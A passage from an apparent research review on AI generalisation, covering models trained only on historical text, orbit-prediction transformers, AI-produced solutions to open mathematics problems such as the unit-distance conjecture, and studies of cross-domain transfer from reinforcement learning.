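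The twin did better than talkie on standard tests. The two models were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie scored lower on factual knowledge. Many of the questions required knowledge that nobody had in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from a different mix of subjects and from scanning errors. The software that turns images of old pages into text often garbles the words. In one experiment, models trained on ordinary scans achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained with equal computation on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern AI systems read old pages more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts.

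The wording of a test can also put a vintage model at a disadvantage. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compare TypewriterLM, which they trained on text from 1700 to 1913, with other models. In one of their tests, HellaSwag, models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The researchers chose scenes on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of them in old-fashioned prose. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would get about 25%. The science questions come from ARC-Easy, a school-level test unrelated to ARC-AGI.

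| Model | Latest text | Weights (billions) | School science | Scenes, modern wording | Scenes, old wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Rewriting the scenes in old wording lowered the modern models' scores by 7 and 12 points and raised two vintage models' scores by about 4. The small change in talkie's score could be chance. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, the rewriting can't simply have made the scenes harder. Some of what looks like poor reasoning in a vintage model is therefore unfamiliarity with modern English. Even so, talkie is weak by current standards, only slightly ahead of a 2019 model with about an eighth as many weights.

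### Python from a few examples

Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models of several sizes could write Python. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by a problem from HumanEval. The score was the percentage of problems that a model would get right at least once in 100 attempts. This measure is generous, because a model that solves a problem only 1% of the time still has a 63% chance of getting credit for it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

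The vintage models did far worse than their web-trained counterparts, whose training data included code. The vintage models' scores rose slowly but steadily with model size and more training. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

In the most interesting success, talkie wrote the decoding function for a shift cipher. The prompt included the encoding function, which uses a shift of five. If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, it computes

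new position = (old position + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26, so that the end of the alphabet wraps around to the beginning. The letter *x* is number 23. Adding 5 gives 28, which leaves a remainder of 2, so *x* becomes *c*. talkie reproduced the function with a single change, a minus sign in place of the plus sign before the 5. Its version takes *c* back to 2 − 5 = −3, which wraps around to 23, or *x*.

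Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is plausible, since people wrote about codes and subtraction long before 1931, and the prompt described the missing function as one that decodes. But talkie could also have succeeded by luck. The line contains three plus or minus signs, so a model that copied it and flipped one sign at random would pick the right one a third of the time, and the test allows 100 attempts. Counting how often talkie changed each sign would show whether it picked the right one more often than chance.

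The gap between the twin models suggests that, at this size, a model's ability to program depends heavily on having read programs. It doesn't show that a vintage model couldn't learn to program, because talkie was given only a few examples and no explanation of the language. The agents that wrote Brainfuck had documentation, an interpreter and years' worth of Python in their training data.

### A hundred thousand software repairs

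In May 2026, ricdomolm, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gave talkie much more practice. According to the model card for *talkie-web-coder*, ricdomolm used the same procedure for both twins, training each base model on 100,000 worked examples of software engineering in which an agent tries to fix a fault in a program. The test was 446 real repair tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, with one attempt at each task per run.

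The 1930 model solved an average of 4.48% of the tasks over five runs, or about 20 tasks per run. The web twin solved an average of 5.75% over three runs, or about 26 per run.

These scores may mean that general language skill carried over. The 1930 model ended up nearly as good as its web twin, even though only the twin had seen code in pretraining. If pretraining mattered for this task, then novels, patents and court reports prepared a model for it almost as well as web text did, which would be hard to reconcile with the coverage view.

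But both twins may have scored too low for a reliable comparison. The web twin solved 31, 23 and 23 tasks in its three runs, so without its best run the gap would have been three tasks instead of six. In contrast, the six agents in the Brainfuck study all scored above 70% on SWE-Bench Verified. The twins may both have solved only the easiest repairs, which could hide a large difference in ability.

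It is also possible that pretraining hardly mattered and both models learned nearly everything they needed from the repairs. These gave them plenty to learn from, about a billion tokens if each of the eight processors handled one full-length sequence at every step. Training a model of the same design on the same examples, but starting from random weights, would help test this. If it scored close to zero, the old text must have contributed something, whereas a score of 4% would mean that neither kind of pretraining made much difference. Marosi and Antal included such a comparison in their chess experiments and found that pretrained models needed far less data than untrained ones.

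### The relativity test

The most ambitious proposal for a vintage model comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Levine and colleagues recount that he has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) outlines a possible test. The experimenters would remove the theory from the training data, give the model only the observations and consistency requirements that physicists had beforehand, and judge whether it could invent principles similar to Einstein's.

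Modern models can't be tested cleanly on this, even with the names disguised, because they may still recognize a theory from its equations. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), an open model with 20 billion weights saw pairs of rival theories, some historical and some invented, and had to identify the one that reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87% of the time when the theories had their usual names and 48% of the time, about chance, when every name was changed. The exception was relativity, where the model chose correctly in all 12 trials even without the names, because the expression 1/√(1 − *v*²) revealed the theory.

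The cutoff date determines which part of Einstein's work the model has to reproduce. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to calculate how much the sun should bend starlight. A model trained on text up to 1911 might therefore have read about the jump that Zahavy thinks language models can't make. It would still have to find the mathematics, which took Einstein until 1915. A cutoff of 1906 would be a better test of the jump itself. Einstein also wrote these papers in German, so a model trained mostly on English might know little about them.

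Michael Hla tried a version of the test with an even earlier cutoff. For a project called Machina Mirabilis, he trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion weights, on text from before 1900. It would have to anticipate special relativity before it could get to the general theory, and it is probably too weak for this. In tests by Luo and colleagues, it scored 23.9% on the harder set of school science questions, no better than guessing, and gave a full and correctly dated account of only 5.6% of events from before its cutoff. Its failure to discover relativity is therefore weak evidence about what larger models could do.

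A near miss by GPT-1900 would also be hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues note that its post-training used answers that a modern language model wrote freely, so a sentence that sounds like Einstein might come partly from those answers. A model that produces many vague statements about light, energy and gravity will also sometimes produce one that a modern reader recognizes. It would be more convincing if the model chose the right idea over its rivals without help and derived a correct number from it, such as the size of the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit.

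Models with later cutoffs could serve as controls when testing whether an earlier model can discover general relativity. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which surveys earlier vintage models, lists the Ranke-4B family, whose models have 4 billion weights and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. If a model trained on text about the theory couldn't explain it or calculate with it, an earlier model's failure to discover it would be uninformative. If the later model could do both, the comparison would begin to separate the difficulty of discovering the theory from the difficulty of explaining and using it.

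### Orbits without gravity

Another experiment tested whether a network that predicts planetary motion well also finds the law behind it. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried to reproduce this step with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position in 10 million sequences of coordinates from simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

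By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. To see whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict forces and examined how it extended the examples to new cases. For orbits in our own solar system, the predicted forces were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for formulas to describe its predictions. Across five samples, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. Moving a planet twice as far away would not change the force, whereas by Newton's law it falls to a quarter. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure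 recovered Newton's law every time.

The same study found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted legal moves, but when they had to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. They had learned what they needed to predict moves, and some of it helped with another task. A transformer pretrained on moves identified which color had more pieces on the board with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that learned this task from scratch.

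The way the experimenters presented the orbits may explain part of the failure. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network started with no information about which bins were adjacent, and it learned only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network learned to tolerate small errors. They then varied how many past positions it received as input.

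With 100 positions, the network's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less precisely. With only two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly. The reason is that, over a short time Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the acceleration that bends it. A network given two positions has to work out the acceleration, while one given 100 can fit an ellipse and follow the curve, which gave better long-range predictions in Liu and colleagues' tests. Training to predict can therefore lead to Newton's force or Kepler's ellipses, depending on which is more useful for prediction. The researchers chose a window of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they had to know what to look for inside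 the network, so the network didn't discover the law independently.

Language models may fail to apply Newton's law where it is relevant, even though their training text describes it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet, along with the strength of the force at 10 of them. The prompt called these numbers "outcomes" and didn't mention force. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining positions were poor. This was a small test on five solar systems, and a current agent that could test formulas by writing and running code might do much better. But a model trained only on old text could have the same trouble making a discovery, even if that text contained every idea required.

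### Leaks and modern helpers

Some later text gets into these corpora despite the cutoff. talkie correctly answers that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and it can give some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. This can happen when a library records the wrong date for a book or when an old book has a modern introduction. Luo and colleagues also found that the recorded date of a journal or series in their own corpus could be the year it began, so volumes published decades later passed the filter. They traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this error.

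They also measured how much the models knew about later events. The conversational version of talkie gave correct information about 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. It never gave the right year for a later event. These figures measure only what a model can state when asked, and a leaked idea might influence its answers in less obvious ways.

How much a leak matters depends on the experiment. A model won't learn to program from a stray footnote about Roosevelt, but in the relativity test, a single sentence about starlight bending near the sun could reveal the central idea. Long-running scientific journals are a likely source of such sentences.

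Post-training can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues began talkie's post-training with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then adjusted the model towards answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier, smaller version answered in the style of an internet list. The repair experiment avoided the problem by starting from the base models.

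Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, requiring every word in TypewriterLM's training answers, apart from common words such as "the", to come from the old passage on which the answer was based. A modern model judged the tuned model's responses slightly worse than GPT-1900's, preferring TypewriterLM's 46.5% of the time. A model can apparently gain most of the ability to follow instructions without a modern model writing its training answers.

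### What a larger vintage model could settle

Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. They also estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest vintage models, and no larger one was known as of early December.

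Researchers could teach a model of that size to program using a textbook, exercises and an interpreter, and measure how much practice it needed to match an otherwise identical model trained on the web. If it could write 50-line programs after one textbook, models would not need millions of programs in their pretraining data to learn to code. If it still produced only one-line answers after a great deal of practice, the coverage view would look much stronger, at least for models of that size.

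The relativity test would probably remain more informative if a model passed than if it failed. A failure could always be due to a lack of data, because the supply of old text is finite and a trillion tokens is less than a tenth of the text in the corpus for Claude Opus 5. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic puzzles that people could have set before the cutoff might make up for some of the missing data without introducing later physics. A success would be much harder to explain away, provided the researchers published the corpus so that others could search it for later text that had leaked in.

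## Do AI solutions to open mathematical problems show transfer?

A model can't have been trained on the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Open problems therefore rule out copied answers more firmly than a new exam does, since new exam questions often resemble old ones. But the model may still have borrowed its method. Unlike a vintage model, which has no access to ideas from after its cutoff, a current model has probably been trained on most of the mathematics on the web, and the decisive technique may have appeared in its training data in a paper on another subject. How much transfer the solution shows depends on how different the problem is from those the technique had already been used on.

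In April 2025, Patel remarked that language models had not "made a single new discovery", although they had memorized nearly every known fact. This view did not last long, but *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a comparison of several fields with data up to August 2026, quotes it as common at the time.

### Solutions that were already in print

Some of the first successes turned out to be rediscoveries. On Christmas morning 2025, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto announced that a language model had solved Problem 333 on a website that collects the questions of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that he had now "fallen for this twice" (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems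 that the site listed as open. With the help of its Gemini model, the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

When a model "solves" a problem that an old paper had already solved, it may have worked out the proof itself or absorbed the paper in training, and outsiders can't tell which. Finding forgotten papers is still useful, though it doesn't count as solving an open problem. Scientific American calls language models "unrivaled in their ability to scour and synthesize the literature", and a model can connect a question to an old paper in different notation, which an ordinary search engine can't do.

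This doubt is much weaker for famous problems. Mossel is right that nobody outside a company can prove a result was missing from its training data, but specialists had worked for decades on the problems solved later in 2026 and would almost certainly have heard of an earlier solution. By contrast, perhaps only a handful of people had ever thought about Problem 333.

### From four problems to hundreds

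In the spring of 2026, AI systems were still mostly solving minor problems. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described the models as good at searching long lists for "low-hanging fruit" and warned of "a big sea of unreported failures". The coverage view predicts this pattern of models applying published methods to questions that experts have neglected.

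On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic reported that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from an early version of Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes a statement that the tokens needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, signed a declaration criticizing the AI companies' conduct. They still wrote that models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics" (Tao 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*).

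OpenAI gave about 4,000 open problems to another unreleased model, and on 6 October it published 722 papers on 372 of them. Most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers by 10 October.

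One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none of them is above 7/8. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the predicted number by at most about *x*^(7/8), or 10¹⁴ when *x* is 10¹⁶. The full hypothesis would lower this bound to roughly the square root of *x*, or 10⁸.

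Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full Generalized Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, which he had found with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checks of all 175,187 files, including a check with a second, independently written program. None of the checks found an error. Within a week, a group at Anthropic had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines.

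*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. This is evidence against the idea that models succeed only on problems experts haven't studied.

Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues also found a share of about a fifth in the October release (78 of 372). Some people had thought that models were mainly good at finding exceptions, because both of the early sensations, the unit-distance and Jacobian results, were counterexamples. A counterexample can come from a long search through candidates, whereas a general proof has to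 cover every case.

### The unit-distance construction

The unit-distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbors at distance 1. Since each pair contains two points, the grid has about 2*n* such pairs.

Erdős saw that a grid can have more pairs at unit distance if one picks a distance other than the grid spacing and rescales the grid to make that distance 1. A point in the grid is at distance √5 from eight others, because 5 = 1² + 2² and one can step 1 across and 2 up, 2 across and 1 down, and so on. It is at distance √65 from sixteen others, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 therefore gives about 8*n* pairs at unit distance.

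The extra neighbors come from a number system called the Gaussian integers. These are the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1, and they form a grid in the plane. In this system some ordinary primes split into two factors. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Choosing one factor of each prime and multiplying gives a point at distance √65 from zero:

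(2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*

(2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*

Each additional prime of this kind offers another choice between two factors and doubles the number of neighbors. But the primes get larger, and the grid has to grow to make room for their product. A grid of *n* points has room for only about log *n* ÷ log log *n* of them, so the number of pairs is about

*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

where *c* is a constant. The term *c*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, so that the exponent always falls back towards 1. He could prove only that the number of pairs is at most about *n*^(3/2), as Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, recount. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture.

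OpenAI's model kept the idea of choosing between factors but replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. OpenAI says these have "richer symmetries", which create many more differences of unit length. Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* outlines the construction, which starts with a number system of degree *f* (the number of independent directions its numbers have) and adds *i* to it. In a suitable system, one prime splits into *f* pairs of factors instead of one pair. If *f* is 10, choosing one factor from each pair gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, compared with two in the Gaussian integers.

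This removes the need for ever-larger primes. One can keep a fixed list of primes and increase *f*. Leaving out many details, the construction then uses about *A*ᶠ points, each with about *B*ᶠ neighbors at distance 1, where *A* and *B* are constants greater than 1. The number of neighbors is therefore

*B*ᶠ = *n*^δ, where δ = log *B* ÷ log *A*

and the total number of pairs is about *n*^(1 + δ). With made-up values of 1,000,000 for *A* and 2 for *B*, δ would be about 0.05. The important point is that δ stays the same however large *n* becomes, and the conjecture does not allow that.

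The hard part is finding number systems of ever-higher degree in which *A* stays constant, because in most sequences the numbers spread out too quickly as the degree rises. Infinite class field towers, which number theorists already knew about, provide exceptions. The theory behind them goes back to a paper by Golod and Shafarevich, which *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) dates to 1964. That theory belongs to algebraic number theory and was not developed to count distances between points in the plane.

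All these tools had been published, but nobody had pointed out in print that Erdős's grid is the simplest member of a large family and that a theory developed for another purpose supplies members with the required property. People may have missed this partly because few specialists in discrete geometry know class field theory, and partly because those who believed the conjecture had little reason to look for a counterexample.

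### How original were the solutions?

Mathematicians who studied the unit-distance proof thought highly of it. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close. Jacob Tsimerman, who announced two months later that he was joining OpenAI, called the construction "intimidating". Within about a week, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers.

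The economist Sendhil Mullainathan says, more cautiously, that the model made small new abstractions from existing ideas. This seems to describe the step from the Gaussian integers to a family of larger systems fairly. The step is small enough to state in a sentence, but specialists missed it for 80 years. A model that could reliably take such steps would be making the kind of contribution found in many good research papers, and would be showing compositional generalization.

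Some of the October results fit the same description. Roman Sauer is known for a trick that replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. He found the trick, and two papers that built on it, in the solutions to two problems that in his view "could not be farther apart". In a response collected in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he wrote that he was stunned. The model had evidently learned the trick from people, but it applied it in ways that Sauer had not thought of.

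The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is important, but the idea behind it is modest. According to Leech and colleagues, the 199-page paper proves a new sieve (a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after others are excluded) and describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. The November proof also clearly draws on earlier work, Stepanov's argument for an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. His argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a zero repeats, and it is hard to find anything like multiplicity among ordinary integers. Alpöge supplied some of the early ideas, and Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with an extremely long chain of theta lifts, a known tool from another part of number theory. By Alpöge's account, Claude far outpaced him near the end, where the argument relied on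 mathematics he had not mastered, so his expertise explains only part of the result.

A few solutions contain objects that look new. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than existing methods do. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, read the model's proof on the night of its release. In messages quoted by her husband, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which was neither of the two codes familiar to specialists. She compared it to the work of aliens and complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without help from an AI. She had only one evening to judge its originality, and poor exposition can make a construction look alien, but she knew the earlier approaches as well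 as almost anyone.

The general-skills view predicted that some solutions would contain new methods, and the Unique Games proof appears to be a case. But most of the solutions that experts have described in any detail combine known methods or apply them in new areas, as the graded view predicted. Human mathematics may be no different. Sauer cites the common saying that mathematicians reuse the same few tricks. For a fair comparison, experts would have to grade the originality of human and AI proofs of similar importance without knowing which were which. This would be difficult while the AI papers are written badly enough to be recognizable.

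### The problems that resisted

The success rates of three large trials show how often models still failed.

| Date (2026) | Developer | Problems tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google DeepMind | 700 Erdős problems | 4 new solutions (0.6%) and 9 old ones found |
| May | Google DeepMind | 353 Erdős problems | 9 solutions (2.5%) |
| October | OpenAI | about 4,000 problems from many fields | about 234 full solutions (6%) and partial results on 138 more |

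The success rates aren't directly comparable because the problems differed, and a developer can get almost any rate by choosing easier or harder problems. DeepMind's May trial covered only problems that someone had already written in formal logic. Rates for OpenAI's earlier releases are uncertain. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumor that the company had tried about 500 problems to get its ten August results, which would be a success rate of 2%. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

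In October the model made no publishable progress on nine problems out of ten. This is weak evidence that it lacks a general ability to do mathematics, because professional mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems, and a person who solved 6% of them would be the most productive mathematician in history. A single failed attempt also doesn't show that a problem is beyond AI. OpenAI says that the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from its standard procedure, and the result probably took far more than three hours of computation. Six weeks later, a mathematician and a different company's model settled the rest of the hypothesis after weeks of work together.

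A list of the problems the model failed to solve would be more informative, but only scattered examples are available. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, found that the October release had settled almost all the major open problems in his field, but not the Whitehead conjecture. The sum-product conjecture for whole numbers was still open when Quanta Magazine described the disproof of the version for real numbers. One can't infer much from two cases. Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, complains that OpenAI has not explained how it selected the problems. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the problems it solved.

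A problem's field has not reliably indicated whether models can solve it either. In the summer, the mathematician Trefor Bazett observed that AI did far better in areas such as graph theory than in others, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Quanta Magazine likewise names number theory, combinatorics and graph theory as the areas most accessible to models. But by October, AI's successes also included major problems in topology, group theory and computational complexity.

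Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in six months, while only 9% of OpenAI's 4,000 yielded even partial results. On the coverage view, this could be because famous problems come with hundreds of papers on related methods, failed attempts and special cases, which give a model more to combine. But famous problems also attract more attempts and more computation, and people may have contributed a good deal to some of the 32 solutions. With a list of all 4,000 problems and their outcomes, researchers could test whether success depends on the amount of relevant literature after allowing for difficulty and effort.

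### Depth in one domain or reach into others

Solutions to open problems are the best evidence so far that models can go beyond their training data. The solutions were new and, where a computer has checked them, correct. They spanned fields whose specialists rarely read one another's papers. Class field towers are far from the geometry of points in the plane by human standards, and Sauer's trick worked on problems he had not connected with it. The coverage view can't explain these results if it holds that models only reproduce existing solutions or adapt them slightly.

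A more careful version of the view that models do well only near their training data can explain these solutions. Mathematics is among the domains in which models have the most training. Its literature sets out the reasoning as well as the conclusions, often in several versions, and people have written it in much the same language of definitions, theorems and proofs for over a century. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning, because computers can check formal proofs as well as final answers. Number theory and geometry may be distant from each other for a person who has ten years to learn one of them, but a model has trained on both, so the distance it had to cover may have been much smaller than it looks to us.

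Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because progress in one easily checked domain has not brought equal progress in others. *How much has discovery accelerated?* compared three kinds of discovery that are fairly easy to verify. Reports of security flaws in software rose sharply in 2026. The widely used program cURL, for example, had 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, 15 of them credited to AI. Mathematics sped up somewhat, though the data stop before the October release. Improvements to algorithms, such as those in the chess program Stockfish or in methods for training small networks, showed no clear acceleration, even though a computer can measure them automatically. Possible reasons given in the paper include differences in spending, in training and in how much companies disclose.

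The mathematical results therefore show great depth within a trained domain, including combinations and some constructions that were not in the data. They provide much less evidence about whether models can transfer to domains with few texts and no reliable way to grade an answer. Researchers could test this more directly within mathematics by withholding a theory from the training data, as Marosi and Antal withheld check from their chess models. If a model trained without class field theory still disproved the unit-distance conjecture, it would have had to invent the missing part. In a cheaper test, mathematicians would invent a new kind of structure, give a model only its definition, and compare the model's first theorems with those of graduate students given the same definition.

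## Does training in one domain improve performance in others?

Training a model in one domain usually changes its performance in others. Whether performance improves or worsens, and by how much, depends on the model, the training method and the domain. Researchers have tested this directly many times since 2025 by training a model in one domain and measuring it in others, mostly with open models of up to 32 billion weights. The proofs of open conjectures are not such a test, because they don't show whether training in mathematics makes a model better at anything else.

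### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not transferred their gains to other domains. The models differed in size, data and training method, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's long worked solutions, and another was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

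| Test (score in percent) | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA, medical exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA, questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
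| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval, recognizing made-up facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

One copy of a model, trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, improved on all eight of the other scores. A second copy, trained to imitate a larger model, improved on two and got worse on six, probably because it picked up the larger model's habits along with its mathematics. Huan and colleagues had both copies write a resignation email and counted the tokens whose ranking among the possible next tokens had changed since training. They found 14 after reinforcement learning and 158 after imitation, including "Hmm" and "Wait", which belong in a long calculation. Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that the model wrote itself, so it is less likely to change the model's style.

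The gains from reinforcement learning look larger than they were, however. Huan and colleagues summarize them with an index:

transferability = average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain in mathematics × 100

The reported index for the four reasoning tests outside mathematics is 79.6. Most of this comes from the planning test, where the score rose sixfold. Without that test, the published scores give an index of about 15.

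A follow-up at Berkeley suggests that much of the planning gain was an artifact. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model on nearly the same problems. Its planning score rose from 54.3% to 66.1%, a gain of 12 points instead of 55. The earlier study reported a similar final score but a much lower starting one. In that study, the untrained model may often have solved the problem but not given the answer in the format the scoring program expected.

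The follow-up also found losses. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the Qwen model gained 19 and 11 points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, 6 in programming and 5 in science. But its score for following instructions fell from 66.2% to 59.6%, and its score for using software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. When Google's Gemma-3-12B was trained on the same problems, its scores changed in the opposite direction on several tests. Its score for using tools rose from 43.3% to 52.6%, and its science and planning scores fell slightly. Gemma had less improvement to transfer, because it had gained only 3 and 4 points on the AIME competitions.

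The Berkeley team explains these mixed results with a simple theory. A model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that work on the training problems more likely, and this preference carries over to similar-looking problems. Suppose a model tries strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and mathematics training leaves only A and B. The same training then raises the chance of picking the right strategy from 30% to 37.5% (0.3 ÷ 0.8) on a new problem that needs B, but lowers it from 20% to zero on one that needs C.

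The team checked part of this theory by comparing 16 solutions to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later solutions used a strategy absent from the earlier ones, though the model may already have been using some of those strategies before training, too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts.

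After training on mathematics problems, which did not include BoxNet puzzles, the model could solve 51% of BoxNet puzzles at least once in 1,024 attempts, up from 34%. On the 2024 AIME, which is much closer to the training problems, that share fell from 90% to 83%, although the model had become far more accurate on a single attempt. The BoxNet result is a small piece of evidence for the general-skills view, since training in one domain let the model solve new problems in another, rather than only making it more consistent.

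### Domains that need their own training

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) covered more domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (such as predicting the output of a program) and questions about tables. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. For each size, they trained one copy per domain on 3,000 problems, plus one copy on all 18,000.

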